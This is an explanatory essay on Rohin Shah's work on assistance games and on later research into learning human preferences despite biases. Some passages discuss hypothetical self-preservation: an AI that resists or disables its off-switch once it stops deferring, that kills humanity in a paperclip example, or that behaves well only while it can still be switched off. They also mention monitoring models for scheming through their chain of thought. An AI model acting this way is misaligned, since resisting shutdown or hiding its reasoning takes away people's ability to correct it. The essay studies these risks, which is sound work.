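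Shah agreed about clarity and agreed that one job is easier than all of them, but he thought this was a point about capability. In his view, safety comes from the AI *trying* to help, which it can do at any level of competence, starting with scheduling meetings, as long as it knows what it can't do. Even the city planner would need to work out what its client meant by a good city. It would do this by reading about urban design, surveying future residents and coming back with drafts, since watching one person go about their life would tell it very little.

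On whether people can check the result, Shah said that an AI could fool you about a city as easily as about your life, and that people who hire personal assistants can generally tell whether they help. Filan answered that they can tell because they give the assistants specific tasks, like doing their taxes. Shah replied with his story about the newsletter, and Filan thought this was a fair reply. The example slightly favours Shah's case, though, because anyone can judge a newsletter design at a glance, and Shah approved each step. Filan's worry applies more to help whose effects are slow or hard to see, where a well-defined task does seem easier to check.

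### Would it let itself be switched off?

Assistance games are attractive partly because they give the AI a reason to accept being switched off. Rohin Shah's newsletter review of *Human Compatible*, a book by CHAI's founder Stuart Russell, explains the model behind this claim. Suppose the AI thinks an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for the person, who knows the true value, to allow the action or press the switch has an expected value of 6, so the AI waits. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting as long as they are wrong less than 40% of the time.

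The AI defers because it is uncertain, and it becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once it has learned everything it can, it will maximise its best estimate of human values and have the usual reasons to resist being switched off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Shah had already made the same point in 2018, in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, as a reason why uncertainty alone doesn't make a utility function safe to maximise.

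*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a deliberately silly example. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which people know and it doesn't. This uncertainty doesn't lead it to let people switch it off, because it can just ask them the colour. Once they answer "red", it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

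Shah replied in his review that this is a problem only if the AI's beliefs about the reward are wrong. If they are right, the AI will know that people don't want to be killed by the time it has nothing left to learn. Russell replied that the AI should never give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero, so that enough evidence can always correct it. Shah thought this could work in principle, but he wasn't sure it was computationally feasible or could cope with preferences that change.

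He also briefly mentioned that the AI might have a wrong model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. This seems to be the more serious problem, and he had worked on it in 2019. If an AI wrongly takes the student's late nights as a sign of enjoyment, seeing more of them will only make it more confident in that reading, however many possible rewards it started with.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in the Astral Codex Ten essay without agreeing. Russell said that an AI whose estimate was only 0.1% off would still get people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would manage alone. This assumes that a small error in the estimate leads to a small loss, which Yudkowsky denied. He expected that any rule people now know how to write down would end up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. He added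 that the AI could foresee the end of its learning and would protect itself in advance. The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

Shah's own position was somewhere between theirs. He had noticed that if the game carries on after the switch, an AI might do best by disabling the switch, doing nothing, and watching until it understood why the person had wanted to press it. He thought this wasn't great but was hardly a catastrophe, unless the AI became confident in the wrong reward. In a later online discussion of Russell's approach, he gave about a 50% chance that one published objection would basically doom a serious attempt at assistance. He considered those odds a good reason to try, since without other objections it would be "blindingly obvious" that researchers should.

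### At DeepMind

Shah was still optimistic about AI. In 2018 he told Perry that alignment looked "pretty tractable". In August 2019, a month after announcing the paper, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who focus on the long-term future (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). His doubts about ambitious value learning were consistent with this optimism because he no longer thought that a good future depended on solving it.

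After he moved to DeepMind, Shah shifted his attention from what people want to what a trained AI ends up trying to do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, he described two ways in which training on human feedback can fail. In one, the AI knows something its trainers don't. If it says something true that they believe is unproven, they mark it as wrong, and it learns to report what people believe. This is a later form of the problem of biased demonstrators. Shah had made the general connection in February 2019, when he wrote that any AI that learns from human feedback has to assume something about how to interpret that feedback.

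The other failure can happen even when all the feedback is correct. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the far right. "Get the coin" and "go right" fit the training equally well, much as several reward functions fit a person's choice of an apple. This problem closely resembles the impossibility result, but the resemblance doesn't show that the 2019 project led Shah to it.

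He still put the risk of extinction from AI pursuing the wrong goals at about 5%, or 10% without the efforts of people focused on the long term, though he said such numbers were close to arbitrary. By December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview recorded that month with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he expected to see most problems coming and to be able to work on them step by step. His team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, according to an extract in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This approach is very different from trying to find a utility function that would be safe to maximise forever.

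In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team now focused more on getting its work into production. They still recommended its 2025 paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, as the best account of the team's overall vision.

Shah's most recent public argument is *The case for reasoning transparency*, which he wrote with Anca Dragan, one of his PhD advisers and a co-author of the 2019 paper. The DeepMind Institute, DeepMind's new outlet for essays on AGI, published it in September 2026. They argue that people can monitor a model for scheming and deception by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告* (2026), they saw a worrying decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and thought regulation might help because competition weakens companies'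 incentive to preserve it.

This may also be linked to the 2019 paper, though more loosely. Shah had warned in 2021 that an AI with the wrong goal might behave well for as long as people could still switch it off. Its behaviour would then look just like that of an AI whose goal was to help, and people would need some other kind of evidence to tell the two apart.

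## Has later research found a way to learn or allow for human biases?

Shah's point from February 2019, that any AI trained on human feedback has to assume something about how to interpret it, applies to the way companies commonly train language models. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Researchers then fit a reward function r to many such choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

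P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

This is Boltzmann rationality with only two options, so it treats a rater's mistakes as random noise.

Suppose our student rates plans that an AI has drafted for the next paper. A four-week plan is worth 1 to the student, and a two-week plan, which will fail, is worth 0. Because of the planning fallacy, the student thinks the two-week plan is worth 2, and so picks it with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or about 73% of the time. Fitting the formula to these choices gives the two-week plan a reward 1 higher than the four-week plan, when it should be 1 lower. More ratings make this estimate more precise but don't correct it, and an AI trained on this reward will learn to write plans that are too short.

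Random mistakes do less harm. If the student had no bias but clicked at random a fifth of the time, the estimated gap would shrink from 1 to about 0.78, and it would still favour the four-week plan.

Ratings, like other behaviour, aren't enough on their own to tell a bias from a preference. Since 2019, researchers have studied how much worse the results are when the model of people is wrong, and some have looked for a better model.

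### What a wrong model costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the effect in simulations. As in the 2019 experiment, they created biased agents by making small changes to value iteration. An algorithm given each agent's exact bias then had to infer, in 20 small random environments, which of 64 reward functions the agent had.

They expected a rational agent to be the easiest to learn from. But given enough data, every bias except one (a distorted perception of gains and losses) made inference easier at some strength of the bias. In one gridworld, a rational agent goes around a hole to reach a large reward whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing, so its route doesn't show whether the smaller reward has value. A short-sighted agent takes the smaller reward if it is worth anything, which makes its preferences easier to infer.

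The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and watching that driver gave the algorithm almost no information. Watching a driver who planned only three steps ahead gave it about half of the available information.

This helps only if the algorithm models the bias correctly. When it treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational, its estimates could end up worse than the ones it started with. That seems to clash with the 2019 experiment, where the Boltzmann assumption did nearly as well as a learned planner on most noisy agents. The results probably differ partly because Chan and colleagues heavily penalised confidence in a wrong reward function, whereas Shah's score depended mostly on finding the best square. Chan and colleagues' measure matters more for an AI that has to decide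 when to stop and ask.

Chan and colleagues also found that a roughly correct model of a bias is often good enough. An algorithm that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better in many cases than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. This supports Shah's view that writing specific biases into the algorithm is the more promising approach in the near term. However, each simulated agent had only one bias, while real people have a mixture. Chan and colleagues didn't test real people because nobody knows their true reward functions, and trying to elicit them would require the same kind of assumptions about bias.

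### How accurate does the model have to be?

Hong and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. If actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The proof makes this person differ from the model only at the actions that the algorithm observes.

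Real people are unlikely to be so perverse, so Hong and colleagues looked for a condition that rules out such behaviour. Their condition, *log-concavity*, roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. If it holds, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the gap between the model and the person's behaviour, so halving the gap halves this bound. They found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but their results with simulated biases were consistent with the bound.

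They also tested ten real people on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumed skilled flying would get the position wrong. As the researchers blended more of the players' real flying style into the model, the estimate steadily improved. This is good evidence from a real human bias, but the case was easy because the unknown reward was a single number and the researchers knew where the pad was in the games from which they learned the flying style.

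Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A model that assumes people are optimal tolerates none. A model that makes the Boltzmann assumption still leads to the right optimal behaviour as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever pattern their other mistakes follow. But many systematic biases violate this condition; for example, the student who relaxes every evening until the last week is most likely to take the wrong action.

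The discount rate is how much less a person cares about rewards the later they come. In all the standard models, even a tiny error in this rate can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite, and showed that the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one however small the error is.

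For example, suppose an algorithm assumes that a person values each reward at 0.9 of what it would have been worth one step earlier. Suppose also that the person gets 900 points for entering the library and loses 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The penalty counts as 900 on entering, so the two cancel out. They don't affect what such a person does, so the algorithm can't tell whether they are part of the person's reward function. But if the person's true rate is 0.91, the penalty counts as 910 and every visit loses 10 points. Scaling up the reward and penalty could make this loss any size.

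Hong and colleagues, by contrast, derived a bound on the error in the reward function inferred for short-sighted people, and this bound shrinks with the error in the discount rate. They could do so because they assumed that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes cases like the library. Skalse and Abate argue that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since a very small reward function and its negative are close together by that measure but lead to opposite behaviour.

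Both criticisms seem right. But Skalse and Abate's theorems describe possible failures, which may be rare in practice, and they say that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these failures. Much probably depends on how many things are unknown. A rough model of people is good enough for finding a landing pad, but there is no comparable guarantee when the goal is to learn everything a person values, with a reward function flexible enough to express it.

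### Could a model of human choices be the planner?

Shah's network had to use a few thousand gridworlds to learn how its demonstrators planned. Researchers can now start from a language model that has already learned a lot about people. Marcel Binz's research group did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made Centaur by further training Llama, Meta's open language model, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did, including when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

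Centaur has passed tests of how well it predicts real people's behaviour, but it doesn't separate what participants wanted from the mistakes they made. In 2019, the method that was best at predicting behaviour inferred a worthless reward.

Centaur might still supply the missing planner. One could describe a task to it with various possible rewards and see which reward makes its predictions match what a person did. Researchers often tell participants in decision-making experiments how they can earn points, so Centaur's training data resemble the tasks with known rewards that Shah gave to Algorithm 1. But this would work only if changing the stated reward changed Centaur's predictions in the same way it changes people's choices.

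Critics have cast doubt on this. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. For instance, if someone has pressed the same key five times, guessing that they will press it again may work well whatever the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the task instructions with an instruction to always answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have done so. The researchers concluded that Centaur has a fundamental problem understanding instructions. To the extent that it predicts choices from earlier ones regardless of the goal, it resembles the planner that takes the apple out of habit, which is compatible with any reward function.

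Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz's group acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich populations. If people understand others by using themselves as a model, as Shah suspected, a planner learned from one population may be inaccurate for another.

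A more modest use of Centaur looks promising. Binz's group studied an experiment in which people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted correctly but this rule did not. People sometimes followed the more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. A weighted mixture of the two strategies fitted the data as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, was easy to understand. Researchers could write rules like this into an IRL algorithm, but they would still have to assume that participants wanted the better product in order to call a rule a mistake.

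No published study seems to have repeated Shah's attempt to learn biases and rewards together at anything like Centaur's scale.

### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address bad ratings that occur because raters misunderstand what the AI has done. In their example, from 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be holding it, and the raters approved. Standard training then rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. If the researchers knew that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could treat the rating as approval of grasping.

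In Lang and Forré's model, an outcome's true score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person values it. A rating uses the same values but multiplies them by the features the rater *believes* are present. One can solve for the values given a correct account of the beliefs and enough ratings, as long as the ratings cover enough different beliefs. If raters never notice a certain kind of flaw, for example, one can't tell from their ratings how much they would mind it.

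This could help the student who believes the paper will take two weeks. The AI would treat approval of the two-week plan as approval of *finishing* in two weeks, and would learn that the student likes to finish early. It wouldn't help a student who knows the plan will fail and picks it anyway to feel better tonight, because the method assumes that people correctly value whatever they believe they are getting.

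Unlike Centaur, this method aims to recover preferences, but the paper is purely theoretical. Someone also has to supply the beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of the AI. The earlier version might have the same blind spots as people. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A language model can imitate what a person would say without representing what that person believes.

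### Getting more information from people

Shah recommended giving an algorithm more information, and his example was T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward function that gives better-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, using the same kind of formula as Bradley–Terry. The hope is that this function will also give a higher total to behaviour that is better than any of the demonstrations.

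The student could rank three past papers: one that missed the deadline, one finished at four in the morning and one finished the evening before. Even if the student planned all three badly, the ranking would show a preference for finishing earlier. T-REX can therefore learn from people who make mistakes but recognise them afterwards. It can't correct a bias that also affects the ranking, as would happen if the student ranked plans before trying them.

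Another approach is to compare what people do with what they say. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, describe a woman who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may be eating the cake in moments of weakness, or she may have mentioned the toast only to impress her friends. Multiplying the probabilities inferred from her words by those inferred from her actions can give a meaningless answer if one set rests on a false assumption. Shah and his colleagues propose that the AI should instead become less certain and consider that she may want the toast, the cake or some compromise between them.

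Suppose a traveler asks an AI assistant for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The assistant should treat all four as flights she might want, including the two in the middle, and check with her before booking. This approach may prevent the assistant from acting on her bias, though it doesn't identify the bias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their method only in a toy environment, and they note that it may fail if both sources of information contain the same mistake.

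A reader of Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) suggested going further and using the disagreement to *learn* the bias. The reader argued that people's preferences stay the same whether they are acting or judging an action, so any difference between their actions and judgments must come from bias. For example, people give more weight to the near future in what they do than in what they approve of. But what people say can be biased too, as with the woman who praises toast to impress her friends. The reader accepted that someone would still have to tell the system what counts as a bias.

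Armstrong's essay is about how much a system would need to be told to distinguish preferences from biases. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational". Once the system has a rough idea of what a preference is, it can learn the rest from psychology papers, Wikipedia and novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. Moral ideas about purity, for instance, reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and Armstrong thinks that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste. The system would sort the labelled examples correctly but go wrong on new ones, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because the categories are unclear.

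Language models have since been trained on much of the material Armstrong had in mind, and they can explain the planning fallacy. This favours his optimistic scenario for textbook biases. It is weaker evidence about cases where people disagree about whether something is a bias, such as whether a smoker who never tries to quit really values smoking. A model that can describe a bias can also still acquire it in training. If its reward comes from ratings like the student's, it may describe the planning fallacy perfectly and still write two-week plans.
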